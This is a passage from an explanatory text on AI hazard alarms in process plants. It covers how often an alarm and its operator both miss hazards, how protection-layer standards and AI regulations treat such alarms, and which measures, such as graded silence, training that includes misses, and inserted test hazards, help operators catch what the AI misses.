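Nearly all the alerts in this example are false alarms, so operators can tell the system is still running mainly from false alarms. A designer who raises the threshold to reduce them also removes that sign. The calculation treats each hour as independent, but in practice alerts tend to come in clusters, which would make long silences more common and a failed alarm even harder to notice.

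### Misses that did not end in an accident

Investigators write reports about misses that led to accidents, but there is usually no investigation when an operator notices a missed hazard in time. Accident reports will therefore include almost no misses that operators caught, whether operators in general catch 10% of them or 99%. This means four accidents can't show how often operators catch misses.

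The Buncefield gauge illustrates how different the full record can look. According to the Competent Authority, it stuck 14 times between the end of August 2005 and the explosion. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and at other times called in the maintenance contractor. People dealt with about 93% of these faults before the tank overflowed, whether or not the 14 include the final failure.

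That figure is too high to use as a catch rate, because the gauge may often have stuck when the tank was far from full and staff had plenty of time to notice. The figure also came to light only because of the explosion. Staff logged only some of the faults, and the depot's operations manager did not know how often the gauge failed. FirstEnergy's alarm program had also failed occasionally before the day of the blackout.

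A missed hazard may cause no accident even when nobody catches it. For five days, trains passed through the faulty section at Fort Totten undetected and nobody intervened. They presumably kept enough speed to roll into the next section, where the system could detect them again. Train 214 was different because it had slowed down behind another train. In 2005, the metro had two near-collisions near Rosslyn station after another section failed to detect stopped trains, and stored data later showed that this section had been faulty since at least 1988. The metro then developed a better test for such faults, but none of the technicians the NTSB interviewed after the Fort Totten accident had heard of it.

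Accident reports can also make clues look stronger than they were at the time. The pressure rise at Texas City seems an obvious sign of an overfilled tower once you know the tower was full. But operators had seen high pressure in earlier startups. They had also departed from the written procedure in most of the 19 startups of the previous five years, for instance by heating the tower beyond its limit, without an explosion. The CSB examined those earlier startups, but most investigations have no such record of normal days for comparison.

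## How much protection do an AI alarm and an operator give together?

Engineers have to estimate how often an alarm and its operator both miss a hazard, because this can't be determined from accident reports. One simple estimate is the alarm's miss rate multiplied by the rate at which an operator working alone overlooks hazards. It is correct only if the hazards that the AI misses are no harder for the operator to notice than any others, and if the operator looks just as carefully with an alarm as without one.

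If the operator acts on every alert, the correct formula is

P(joint miss) = P(AI misses) × P(operator misses, given that the AI has missed)

Operators also ignore some true alerts. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, therefore use a fuller version with a term for each case:

P(joint miss) = P(AI misses) × P(operator fails | AI misses) + P(AI alerts) × P(operator fails | AI alerts)

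The best alarm that Onnasch and colleagues gave their students missed 6.25% of engine failures, while students with no alarm missed 26.8%. Multiplying the two rates predicts that the alarm and the student would both miss 1.7% of failures. They actually both missed 4.2%, or 2.5 times the prediction, but this was still far below 26.8%, so the alarm was well worth having. Multiplying was more accurate for the two worst alarms, where the observed rates were only 11% to 13% above the predictions.

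The observed figure may also include alerts that students ignored. If they ignored 2.7% of alerts, that would explain the whole excess.

### Hazards that are hard for both

The AI and the operator can both miss a hazard more often than multiplying their miss rates would suggest, even if neither influences the other. Suppose that 90% of a plant's hazards are easy to detect, and that the AI misses 5% of these and the operator 20%. Of the 10% that are hard to detect, the AI misses 60% and the operator 80%. Overall, the AI misses 10.5% of hazards and the operator 26%, and multiplying these rates gives 2.7% joint misses. The true figure is 5.7%, and most of these misses are hard hazards.

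Strigini and colleagues express the difference as a covariance, which measures how far the two miss rates rise and fall together from one kind of hazard to another:

P(both miss) = AI's average miss rate × operator's average miss rate + covariance

The covariance in this example is 3 percentage points. It would be negative if the AI were best at detecting the hazards that people find hardest, and the pair would then miss fewer hazards than the product of their miss rates predicts. A designer might therefore prefer an AI with a lower overall hit rate if it catches hazards that operators overlook.

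Strigini and colleagues, who studied mammogram software, doubt that this formula fits the way people use the software, because the formula assumes that readers search the whole image as if they had no software. They prefer the version with a term for each case, which allows the software to affect the reader in any way, and they calculate it separately for easy and difficult images.

### What silence adds

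In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) tested professional readers on 60 sets of mammograms, half of which contained a cancer. They deliberately chose many cancers that the CAD software had missed. Twenty readers saw the images with the software's marks, and 19 others saw them without.

| Cancers | Missed by readers without the software | Missed by readers with it |
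|---|---|---|
| 10 marked correctly | 10% | 19% |
| 11 marked only in the wrong place | 34% | 47% |
| 9 with no marks | 54% | 79% |
| All 30 | 32% | 48% |

The readers without the software missed 32% of all the cancers but 54% of the ones the software failed to mark. They never saw the software's output, so the difference must come from the images. When readers had the software and it marked nothing, they missed 79%. The cancers the software missed were therefore also harder for people to find, which raised the miss rate by 22 percentage points, and the lack of marks apparently raised it by another 25.

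The effect of silence is less certain, because different people read with and without the software, and the researchers did not assign them at random. Readers with the software also missed more of the correctly marked cancers, though that difference was not significant. They recalled slightly fewer healthy women, so they may have needed stronger evidence before recalling anyone. Lower qualifications are unlikely to explain the misses, because 12 of the 20 readers with the software were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without it.

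Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the images. Without them, the three miss rates fall from 32% to 27%, from 54% to 46%, and from 79% to 67%, but the pattern stays the same.

The readers with the software already knew it from an earlier trial, in which it missed about 30% of cancers, but in this experiment it missed two-thirds. Only ten readers returned a questionnaire about the change, and four of them thought the software had missed the same share as before. The experiment shows what can happen when a familiar aid suddenly gets much worse, as an AI alarm might after a plant changes its feedstock. It is weaker evidence about an aid whose quality stays the same.

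The effect of an aid also depends on who uses it. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini, 2013) found that a computer aid helped readers who were less skilled at telling cancers from healthy tissue and hindered those who were more skilled. A plant that tests an alarm on its weaker operators could therefore overestimate how much the alarm helps its best ones.

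An aid can also reduce misses while increasing total harm. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) point out that this happens if the aid helps with common cases but leads people to overlook a few rare ones with more serious consequences.

### Where a better AI would help

Strigini and colleagues illustrate their model with numbers that are invented but of a realistic size. They divide cancers into easy and difficult cases.

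| | Easy cases | Difficult cases |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers in ordinary screening | 90% | 10% |
| Software misses | 7% | 41% |
| Reader misses when the software marks the cancer | 14% | 40% |
| Reader misses when the software does not | 18% | 90% |

Together, the reader and the software miss 18.9% of cancers. If developers cut the software's misses on easy cases to a tenth, the joint miss rate falls only to 18.7%. The same improvement on difficult cases reduces it to 17.1%, even though difficult cases are much rarer.

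The reason is that the software's output hardly changes the reader's decision on an easy case. When the software misses the cancer, the reader's miss rate is 4 percentage points higher for an easy case and 50 points higher for a difficult one. Strigini and colleagues call this increase the importance index.

Even perfect software would leave 16.6% of cancers undetected in this example, because readers dismiss some of the cancers it marks. In a plant, the corresponding limit is the share of true alerts that operators don't act on. The calculation assumes that people respond to the improved software as they did to the old version, and the benefit would shrink if they became less attentive.

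The importance index can be large even if the software didn't influence readers, because some cases in a "difficult" group may be harder than the rest, and both the software and the reader may fail on those. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers also need results from people reading without the software, as in the experiment with 60 sets of mammograms.

### From joint misses to accidents

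The simplest estimate of accident frequency multiplies the number of hazards per year by the probability of a joint miss. Suppose a plant has one hazard a year and every joint miss causes an accident. With the students' figures, the result is:

| | Joint misses | One accident every |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 26.8% | 3.7 years |
| Alarm, if the errors were independent | 1.7% | 60 years |
| Alarm, as observed | 4.2% | 24 years |

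An engineer who assumed that the alarm and the operator miss hazards independently would expect one accident in 60 years, but the observed rate implies two or three. These miss rates come from students in a simulator, so they don't apply directly to a plant. Even so, making the same assumption with a plant's own miss rates would make the plant look safer than it is.

Human reliability analysis, which estimates how often people make errors in hazardous work, has a standard correction for dependence. Swain and Guttmann's 1983 handbook for US nuclear plants, known as THERP, defines five levels of dependence, each with a formula. The formulas convert N, the failure rate under independence, into the failure rate after an earlier failure. The last two columns of the table apply them to the students.

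| Dependence | Formula | Operator misses, given an AI miss | Joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 27% | 1.7% |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 30% | 1.9% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 37% | 2.3% |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 63% | 4.0% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 6.25% |

The observed 4.2% is close to the figure for high dependence. THERP deals with successive human tasks, so applying it to an AI and an operator goes beyond its scope. Analysts also have to choose the level of dependence by judgement, and that choice can greatly change the estimate. Under the high-dependence formula, even an operator who would normally overlook only 1% of hazards would overlook about half of those that the AI missed.

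### What a plant may claim for an alarm

Plants rarely depend on an alarm alone. They also use other protection layers, such as relief valves and automatic shutdowns, each meant to stop an accident even if the others fail. In layer of protection analysis, engineers estimate how often an accident will happen by multiplying the frequency of the event that starts it by each layer's probability of failure on demand. If the event happens once a year, an alarm with operator response fails one time in ten, and a relief valve fails one time in a hundred, the estimate is one accident every 1,000 years.

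Multiplying the failure probabilities of protection layers is valid only if the layers fail independently. The operator's response depends on the alarm, so the two count as one layer.

*Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, classifies these alarms by how much they reduce risk. An alarm that reduces risk by a factor of up to ten is a low-integrity function. If a plant claims a larger reduction, the alarm counts as a safety instrumented system, and the plant should follow IEC 61511, the international standard for such systems in the process industry.

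IEC 61511 allows an operator to be part of a safety instrumented system. Derbyshire (2023), in *The use of an Operator as a SIL1 component*, reviews a tool for justifying this role when a storage tank might overflow. SIL 1 is the lowest of the standard's safety integrity levels and means reducing risk by a factor of 10 to 100.

The limit is stricter for an alarm in the ordinary control system. According to a podcast by Kenexis, a process-safety consultancy, IEC 61511 lets a plant credit that system, as a protection layer, with reducing risk by at most a factor of ten. The standard also limits how many times a plant can count the control system in one accident scenario.

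HSE's *Control systems* gives 10% as the typical probability that an operator fails to act correctly on demand, and 1% as the lowest achievable with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. Any alarm hardware or software must be reliable enough to match these figures, which leaves little room for error by the AI.

The next table combines those two figures with the hit rates from the 10,000-hour example. In it, the alarm function fails if the AI misses the hazard or the operator doesn't act on the alert.

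| AI's hit rate | Risk reduction with a typical operator | Risk reduction with the best operator |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 100 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 56% | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 27% | 1.3 | 1.4 |

With a typical operator, only an AI that never misses a hazard reaches a protection factor of ten. An AI that misses one hazard in five can't reach ten with any operator, because its misses limit the factor to five.

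In theory, the 95% setting reaches 17 if the operator almost never fails. But it also gives a false alarm in 20% of normal hours, and *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* treats nuisance alarms and alarm floods as affecting how dependable operators are. An engineer therefore can't combine the hit rate of a low threshold with the operator reliability expected in a control room with few alarms.

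Operators who notice hazards the AI alarm missed lower the accident rate. But their vigilance is hard to count as a separate layer of protection, because the same people respond to the alerts and may become less vigilant when the alarm is silent.

### Can an AI share sensors with the control system?

Many AI alarms read data that the plant already collects, which is much cheaper than installing new sensors. Whether such an alarm can count as an independent layer of protection depends on what starts the accident.

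*Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer*, an article on the trade site The Petro Solutions, accepts a failure probability of 10% for an alarm with operator response only if the alarm is independent of the initiating cause. The alarm must not use any transmitters, communication networks, input and output cards or valves involved in that cause.

At Buncefield, one stuck gauge disabled three alarms. An AI that read only that gauge would have given no independent protection either, even if it ran on its own computer.

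If a cracked bearing starts the accident instead, an AI that reads the existing vibration sensor could still qualify, as long as the sensor works and no other layer in the calculation relies on it. Whether the AI counts can therefore depend on the scenario.

A sensor shared by the AI and the operator also sets a lower limit on how often both miss a hazard. If the sensor fails in 1% of hazards and neither has other evidence, both will miss that 1%, however good they are. A better model can't remove this limit unless it uses data from another source.

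### What the rules on AI say about misses

International standards bodies have written guidance on AI in safety functions, but the detailed requirements are recent. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces ISO/IEC TR 5469, the international technical report on the subject. Its introduction warns of one of the main causes of misses: a learned model can give too much weight to common data and overlook extreme but critical conditions.

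The report also covers the choice of performance measures, changes in the data over time, diverse backup systems and conventional software that keeps an AI within safe limits. As a technical report, it provides information only, so it can't require a plant to meet a maximum miss rate.

BSI, the British standards body, says in a proposal for follow-up work that existing functional safety standards do not comprehensively address AI. Part 1 of the planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will set requirements for AI inside safety functions and for conventional safety functions that guard against an AI's errors, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from DIN, the German standards body.

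Part 1 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* is meant to be used with existing functional safety standards, so it would not replace IEC 61511 for a plant. Its stated scope covers risk factors in general and does not single out misses. Part 3 will give examples, and its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

The EU's AI Act deals more directly with the operator. It classes an AI system as high-risk if the system is a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, or in certain other critical infrastructure. An AI alarm on a gas network could therefore be high-risk, while the same alarm in a chemical plant might not be.

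Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limitations and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which is one reason operators overlook hazards the AI misses. The Act also requires developers to declare the system's accuracy, but it sets no maximum miss rate. When hazards are rare, a system can miss many of them and still have high overall accuracy.

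The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest.

Guidance for industrial control systems is also general. In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and other countries published joint principles for AI in operational technology (the computers and controllers that run physical equipment). The principles call for human oversight and fail-safe arrangements but set no limit on missed hazards.

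The nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint principles in 2024 that relate the precautions a plant needs to the AI's autonomy and the consequences of its failure. An alarm has little autonomy because the operator makes the decision, but a miss can have severe consequences, so a plant that considered only autonomy would take too few precautions.

### Who answers for a joint miss?

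After an accident, it is easy to blame the operator, who was on duty and could have stopped the process. Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, distinguish role responsibility, meaning the duties an employer assigns to a person, from causal responsibility, meaning what the person actually contributes to the outcome. Their measure of causal responsibility is

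responsibility = H(X | Y) / H(X)

Here X is the operator's action and Y is the system's output. H(X), the entropy of the action, measures how uncertain it is. H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the output is known. Responsibility ranges from 0, when the output completely determines the action, to 1, when the operator acts independently of the system.

Douer and colleagues applied the measure to a cheese factory in Israel, where a sensor alerts the control room when a milk tank is empty. The operator then starts an automatic cleaning cycle. About once in 4,000 alerts, the tank still contains milk, and the detergent ruins it. The loss averages 5,040 shekels. Leaving the control room to inspect a tank that turns out to be empty costs 750 shekels.

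The operators estimated that they could judge a tank's state correctly 90% of the time without the sensor. Even when an operator suspects a false alert, the chance that the tank contains milk is only about 0.2%. The best strategy is therefore to obey every alert, which makes the operator's causal responsibility zero.

Douer and colleagues asked five people at the factory how responsible an operator was for ruining a full tank by obeying a false alert. The control-room operator among them assigned little responsibility, but the shift supervisor assigned full responsibility, and two managers gave similar ratings. The researchers acknowledge that five answers are only anecdotal evidence.

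That case involved a false alarm, but the measure also applies to misses. Suppose the compressor operator can't see any raw data and stops the machine at every alert. The alarm then determines every action, so the operator's responsibility is zero, including for hazards the AI misses.

Suppose the operator can check the compressor every hour, with or without an alert, using a method that finds 80% of hazards and never reports one that isn't there. With the same costs as before, the check is worthwhile, and the operator should stop the machine only when it reveals a hazard. For the alarm with an 80% hit rate, the operator's responsibility is then about 77%, because the check matters much more than the alert.

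The calculation has to use the operator's best strategy, as Douer and colleagues do for the factory. If it used actual behaviour, an operator who could check but never did would also score zero, despite being negligent. The measure is also an average over all hours, so it can't be used to decide who is to blame for one accident. An operator with 77% responsibility may have checked properly on the day of the accident and been unlucky.

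An operator's low responsibility score does not show who is responsible for the rest. The AI's output depends on the developer's model, the plant's sensors and the threshold someone chose. Courts decide legal liability by other rules. But if a plant gives its operators no way to check for hazards when the alarm is silent, it has little basis for holding them responsible for the ones the alarm misses.

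## Which measures help operators catch what the AI misses?

A plant can try to help its operators catch more of the hazards the AI misses by giving them more information, training them differently, changing their routine or redesigning the alarm. Researchers have tested many such measures, but most of their experiments count all errors together. A measure can improve overall performance by persuading people to trust the AI more when it gives no alarm, but they then look less for hazards it has missed, and the combined count hides this.

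### Telling operators how often the AI is wrong

*Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) compared three ways of describing an alarm's errors. Sixty students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a target and searched images from simulated drones for a person. They could see only one task's display at a time. A detector announced threats and was right in 74% of trials in one block and 90% in another.

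| What the researchers told the students | Silences left unchecked, 74% / 90% detector | Correct threat decisions, 74% / 90% detector |
|---|---|---|
| PPV and NPV | 84% / 91% | 86% / 91% |
| Overall accuracy | 47% / 80% | 84% / 90% |
| Hit rate and rate of correct silence | 38% / 60% | 85% / 90% |

Students who knew the predictive values checked least when the detector was silent, but made about as many correct decisions as the others. Students who knew only the hit rate and the rate of correct silence steered worst and had the lowest total score. Knowing the predictive values therefore saved students effort but didn't help them detect more threats. The detector missed only three threats per student, and the paper doesn't report results for those separately.

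Du and colleagues call the first group's behaviour more appropriate because it came close to the NPV. They argue that if silence is right 92% of the time, a person need only check 8% of silent cases. But nobody knows in advance which 8%. If all silent cases look alike, it is worth checking either all of them or none, depending on how serious a miss is. These students lost at most five points for a missed threat.

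When the compressor's AI gives no alert, there is no hazard 99.98% of the time. An operator who hears only that figure will probably stop checking, even though a $500 check pays for itself if it finds a quarter of the missed hazards. Telling operators that the AI misses two hazards in ten, and that each miss could cost $10 million, would be more useful. Du and colleagues suggest testing plain counts like these instead of probabilities.

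In a 2004 experiment by Bagheri and Jamieson, the automation's errors were misses. The researchers told participants that the automation caught either slightly under 100% or slightly above 50% of abnormal readings. A comparison with an earlier study, in which people did not have this information, showed no sign that it helped.

Information about false alarms has done no more to improve detection. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021), 70 people from a university searched sonar images for mines with the help of an aid. The aid gave 6 false alarms and 11 misses per 100 images at one setting, and 12 false alarms and 5 misses at the other. Participants who knew the false-alarm rate trusted the aid more, and the amount of evidence they needed before reporting a mine changed less when the setting changed. But they were no better at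 telling mines from the seabed. With the second setting, participants did worse than they had without the aid after practice.

The information in this experiment was also partly wrong. The script gave the false-alarm rate as a share of all images, but it was a share of only the half without mines, so the stated rate was twice the true one. As printed, the script also pairs more false alarms with fewer detected mines, the reverse of how the aid worked. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of accurate information.

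A general warning seems to do little for professionals either. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong AI advice even after researchers had told them the system was unreliable.

### Showing what the AI has considered

An operator might catch more errors if the display showed how the AI reached its result. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), 193 people chose vehicles for simulated missions with advice from an aid that was correct in either 65% or 90% of missions. Some of its errors resembled misses because it left a factor, such as a thunderstorm, out of its calculation. A detailed display showed a symbol for each factor the aid had counted, so people could see an omission as a missing symbol.

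With the detailed display, people handled good advice correctly 94% of the time, compared with 88% with a simpler display. They also decided faster (13.5 seconds instead of 18.0) and reported a slightly lower workload. But the detailed display did not help them catch the more reliable aid's mistakes. They rejected its wrong advice 65% of the time, compared with 67% with the simpler display. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people did not study the extra information closely when the aid was usually right, though the study did not track where people looked.

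A related measure is to display the AI's confidence. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* recommends this after finding that AI assistance can lead to serious diagnostic errors, but notes that its effect on pathologists' training would need a separate long-term study.

A simpler change to the display had a more encouraging result. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) analysed the decisions of five radiologists who read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart. In three of the sessions, a simulated AI labelled each image normal or abnormal, and it wrongly labelled four cancers as normal.

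| Session | Radiologists' misses on those four cancers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% |
| AI label, saved in the patient's file | 33.0% |
| AI label, deleted afterwards | 26.7% |
| AI label, saved, with a box around each suspicious area | 20.7% |

The boxes reduced misses on images that had no box, and they did not increase false positives. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes save effort on the images labelled abnormal, which leaves radiologists more attention for the rest. Deleting the AI's results was meant to make it easier for radiologists to disagree with the AI, since nobody could later find that they had overruled it. Deletion had no significant effect on misses on images without a box (p = 0.13), but it did slightly reduce false positives.

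Five radiologists each read four cancers, making only 20 readings per session, so the improvement with boxes amounts to two or three readings. The session with boxes always came last, after the radiologists had seen every image three times. Even with boxes, they missed far more of these cancers than they had without AI.

### Grading the alerts

In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed likelihood alarms, which have two or more levels of alert so that people can tell a probable hazard from a possible one. Their experiment had only four participants, but a later one tested the idea on 60 people in a simulated chemical plant like the one Zirk and colleagues used. Half of the participants had a plain alarm. The others received the same alerts divided into red alarms, which were right 88% of the time, and amber warnings, which were right much less often.

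| | Plain alarm | Red alarm | Amber warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acted on, without access to raw data | about 70% | 99% | 31% |
| Acted on directly, with access to raw data | 1% | 63% | 1% |
| Checked first, with access to raw data | 92% | 37% | 92% |

Without the raw data, people with graded alerts made fewer wrong decisions. With the raw data, both groups made far fewer mistakes and did about equally well. People with graded alerts also did better on their other task, because they spent less time responding to alerts or checking them. But those without raw data to check ignored about two-thirds of the amber warnings, including any that were true.

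Grading alerts does not help operators catch hazards that the system scores as normal, because the grades only divide scores above the alert threshold. Adding an amber level below that threshold catches more hazards but also produces more false alerts, just as lowering the threshold would.

### Grading the silence

An alarm could also divide the scores below its threshold. In the 10,000-hour example, the alarm that catches 80% of hazards has a threshold of 1.64 standard deviations above normal. Its display could show "uncertain" for scores between 0.84 and 1.64, and "clear" for anything lower.

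| Display during silence | Hours | Missed hazards | Risk per hour | A $500 check pays if it finds more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 1,500 | 1.5 | 1 in 1,000 | 5% of hazards |
| Clear | 7,992 | 0.5 | 1 in 16,000 | 80% |

The uncertain hours make up 16% of the silent hours but contain three-quarters of the missed hazards. If a check finds half of the hazards present, checking every silent hour would cost $4.7 million and prevent one accident on average, while checking only the uncertain hours would cost $750,000 and prevent 0.75. If an accident costs $10 million, checking only the uncertain hours would save about $1.5 million more, after subtracting the cost of the checks.

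The benefit depends on missed hazards having scores near the threshold. A failed sensor or a fault unlike anything in the training data may produce a normal score. The display would then show "clear", giving operators a new reason not to check for hazards themselves.

In the breast screening programme described in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists can open a list of only the examinations the AI has labelled normal and read them one after another. Some radiologists read all of these first, then switched to other software for the rest. This saves time, but it also puts any cancers the AI missed in a list where radiologists expect to find none. The study did not compare this arrangement with a list that mixes the examinations labelled normal with the others.

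### Letting trainees experience misses

Experiencing misses has had a much larger effect than being told about them. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft's life-support system and analysed the results of 23 of them. An automated aid announced faults and suggested a diagnosis for each. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. For about half of them, it missed two of the ten faults during training, and they learned of these misses from feedback after each training unit. The aid worked perfectly for the other students.

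In the 100-minute test, the aid announced the first nine faults and missed the tenth. Eight of the ten students who had only heard the warning (80%) did not respond before the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with two of the eleven who had experienced misses (18%). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01), but the sample is too small to show how large the effect is.

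The students who had experienced misses checked more often in the two minutes before a fault, requesting information about 19 times per minute compared with 14 for those who had not. The paper gives no results for the students' two secondary tasks, so it is unknown whether the extra checking hurt their performance on those tasks.

By the second miss, three faults later, the groups hardly differed (22% and 18%). The first group seems to have learned from a single miss during the test what the others had learned in training, but in a plant, that first miss could cause an accident.

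The training worked only for the type of error the students had experienced. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the test, 74% of students accepted it, with no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues describe the reverse result from an earlier experiment, in which trainees who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not look more often while the aid was silent.

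Training on an AI alarm should therefore include hazards that the alarm misses. A trainee who has seen only false alarms may learn to question alerts but still assume that no alert means no hazard. This is an inference, because these experiments compared misses with wrong diagnoses, not with false alarms.

The effect can last at least a couple of hours. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested 88 engineering students in a similar simulator with an aid that gave some wrong diagnoses. About 20% of students accepted a wrong diagnosis if it was their first, compared with 4.5% of those who had seen one at the start of the session. Among students who worked for two hours, those who had seen an early error slowly regained trust in the aid but kept checking 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% for those who had not.

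Nobody knows whether the habit would survive months without a miss. In another simulator experiment, 45 people trained with either a reliable aid or a faulty one and returned for a test a week later. Differences in trust between these groups disappeared during the test. People who had trained with misses were very prone to accept a wrong diagnosis.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency, even in experts, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The life-support experiment partly fits that conclusion, since the warning alone failed and 18% of the students with experience still overlooked the first miss. But a fall from 80% to 18% would be well worth having, even without full prevention.

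Feedback during work can instead make people follow the aid more. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) had 80 students sort good products from faulty ones. Alone, the students had a d′ of about 1.8. With an aid whose d′ was 2.6, they reached 2.0 without feedback and 2.5 when they learned after each decision whether they had been right. Students who got feedback followed the aid more, even when it indicated that a product was good. That was sensible because the aid was better than they were, but people who follow an aid in this way don't catch the faulty products it misses. With an aid worse than they were, students did worse than they had alone, and feedback didn't help.

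### Judging before seeing the AI's output

If operators first judge a case without seeing the AI's output, a missing alert can't influence that judgment. Many approved medical AI products are used this way, according to *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography*. The radiologist reads the images alone and then reviews them with the AI's results, so every case has to be read twice.

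Operators who make a judgement before seeing the AI's answer are still not fully protected from its errors. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* examined how people changed their diagnoses after AI feedback. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 4.3% among radiographers and 9.6% among students. These figures combine misses with other AI errors. The radiographers trusted the AI less, which may have kept them closer to their first diagnosis.

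A stricter version keeps the human and AI judgements separate until the end. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* summarises the ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which AI replaced one of the two radiologists who normally read each mammogram. The programme found about as many cancers with half as many independent human readings, but 38% more cases needed a further review to settle disagreements. The evidence comes from professionals using a working AI, but it doesn't show what share of the AI's misses the radiologist caught.

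*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of eye photographs, points out that a further review can correct an AI's error only if the human readers do not make the same error.

### Scheduled checks

A plant operator doesn't review a stream of images that each require a decision, so to judge independently of the AI, they would need set times to look at each machine's raw data before opening the AI's display. They would then check on schedule, whatever they thought of the alarm.

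Suppose the compressor's crew makes one $500 check every 24 hours, which costs about $208,000 over 10,000 hours. If each missed fault stays detectable for at least a day and a check finds half of them, the checks prevent one of the two expected accidents. If faults seize the machine within six hours, only a quarter of them will coincide with a check, and the checks prevent one accident in eight. At these costs, the checks still save more money than they cost, but they protect poorly against fast hazards.

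A schedule also can't guarantee that operators pay attention. Eleven students in the experiment by Manzey and colleagues accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end. Five of them had opened every reading they needed, but four of those five could not correctly recall what they had seen. Asking operators to write down a value and compare it with yesterday's might help more than asking them to tick a box, but these experiments did not test that.

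### Inserting test hazards

Airport baggage scanners can insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and then report whether the screener caught them. A plant could similarly display a false vibration trend occasionally while the AI alarm stayed silent. One test a week would be about 60 in 10,000 hours. The operator would then have something to find in about one in 150 silent hours, instead of one in 4,700.

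The tests would also measure how often operators catch hazards the AI misses, which plants can rarely learn from real misses. If operators caught the hazard in 15 of the first 20 tests, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate would run from about 51% to 91%. That range is wide, but 20 tests would be enough to identify a crew that catches almost nothing.

The closest evidence that such tests would keep operators alert comes from the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, in which far fewer students overlooked the second miss after they had encountered the first. The experiment did not test artificial hazards during months of routine work.

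Test hazards create risks in compressor monitoring that they don't create in baggage screening. An operator might stop the compressor because of a test, at a cost of $200,000, so the software has to reveal the test before the shutdown takes effect. The false trend must also never hide the real one. Operators may lose time wondering whether a real hazard is a test. Engineers can insert only the kinds of fault they have thought of.

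### Showing that the monitor works

A regular signal can confirm that the alarm is running, with a warning to the control room if the signal stops. This helps most when the alarm catches nearly all hazards. Suppose the signal cut the chance of an unnoticed failure from 1% to 0.01%. With the earlier alarm that catches 99.9% of hazards, an operator who hears nothing could then divide the odds of a hazard by about 860 instead of 86. With the alarm that catches 80%, the signal would make almost no difference.

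A signal that shows the alerting system is working has to cover the whole path from the sensor to the operator's screen. In 2003, a signal from the restarted server alone would have falsely reassured FirstEnergy's computer staff. A better test sends a known abnormal reading through the system and checks that an alert appears on the screen. This test won't detect a faulty sensor unless it starts at the sensor.

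### Warning when conditions are unfamiliar

Engineers can also add a warning for conditions that the training data did not cover. The software measures how far the current readings are from its training examples and warns the operator when the distance passes a limit. The operator then knows that the absence of a hazard alert is weaker evidence of safety than usual.

Suppose 5% of hours are unfamiliar and one of the two missed hazards occurs in them. If the warning identifies those hours correctly, the risk in an unfamiliar silent hour is about 1 in 475, compared with 1 in 9,000 in the other silent hours. Even a check that finds 3% of hazards would be worth $500 in the unfamiliar hours.

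The warning adds most to software trained to recognise particular faults, because that software may classify a new fault as normal. A detector trained only on healthy behaviour often reacts to unfamiliar readings anyway, so a new feedstock is more likely to cause false alarms. The warning adds little to either kind of software when the symptoms are weak but the conditions are familiar, as with the sticking valve in the Tennessee Eastman simulation. It also needs its own threshold, so it will produce some misses and false alarms itself.

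### Adding a second detector

A second detector can catch some of the hazards the first one misses, but so can lowering the first detector's threshold. Suppose each detector catches 80% of hazards with a 5% false-alarm rate, and the operator receives an alert if either responds. If their false alarms are independent, the combined false-alarm rate is 9.75%. The first detector alone would catch 88% of hazards if its threshold were lowered to give the same false-alarm rate.

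| Second detector catches | Combined hit rate | Hit rate from lowering the first threshold instead |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of the first one's misses | 96% | 88% |
| 50% | 90% | 88% |
| 15% | 83% | 88% |

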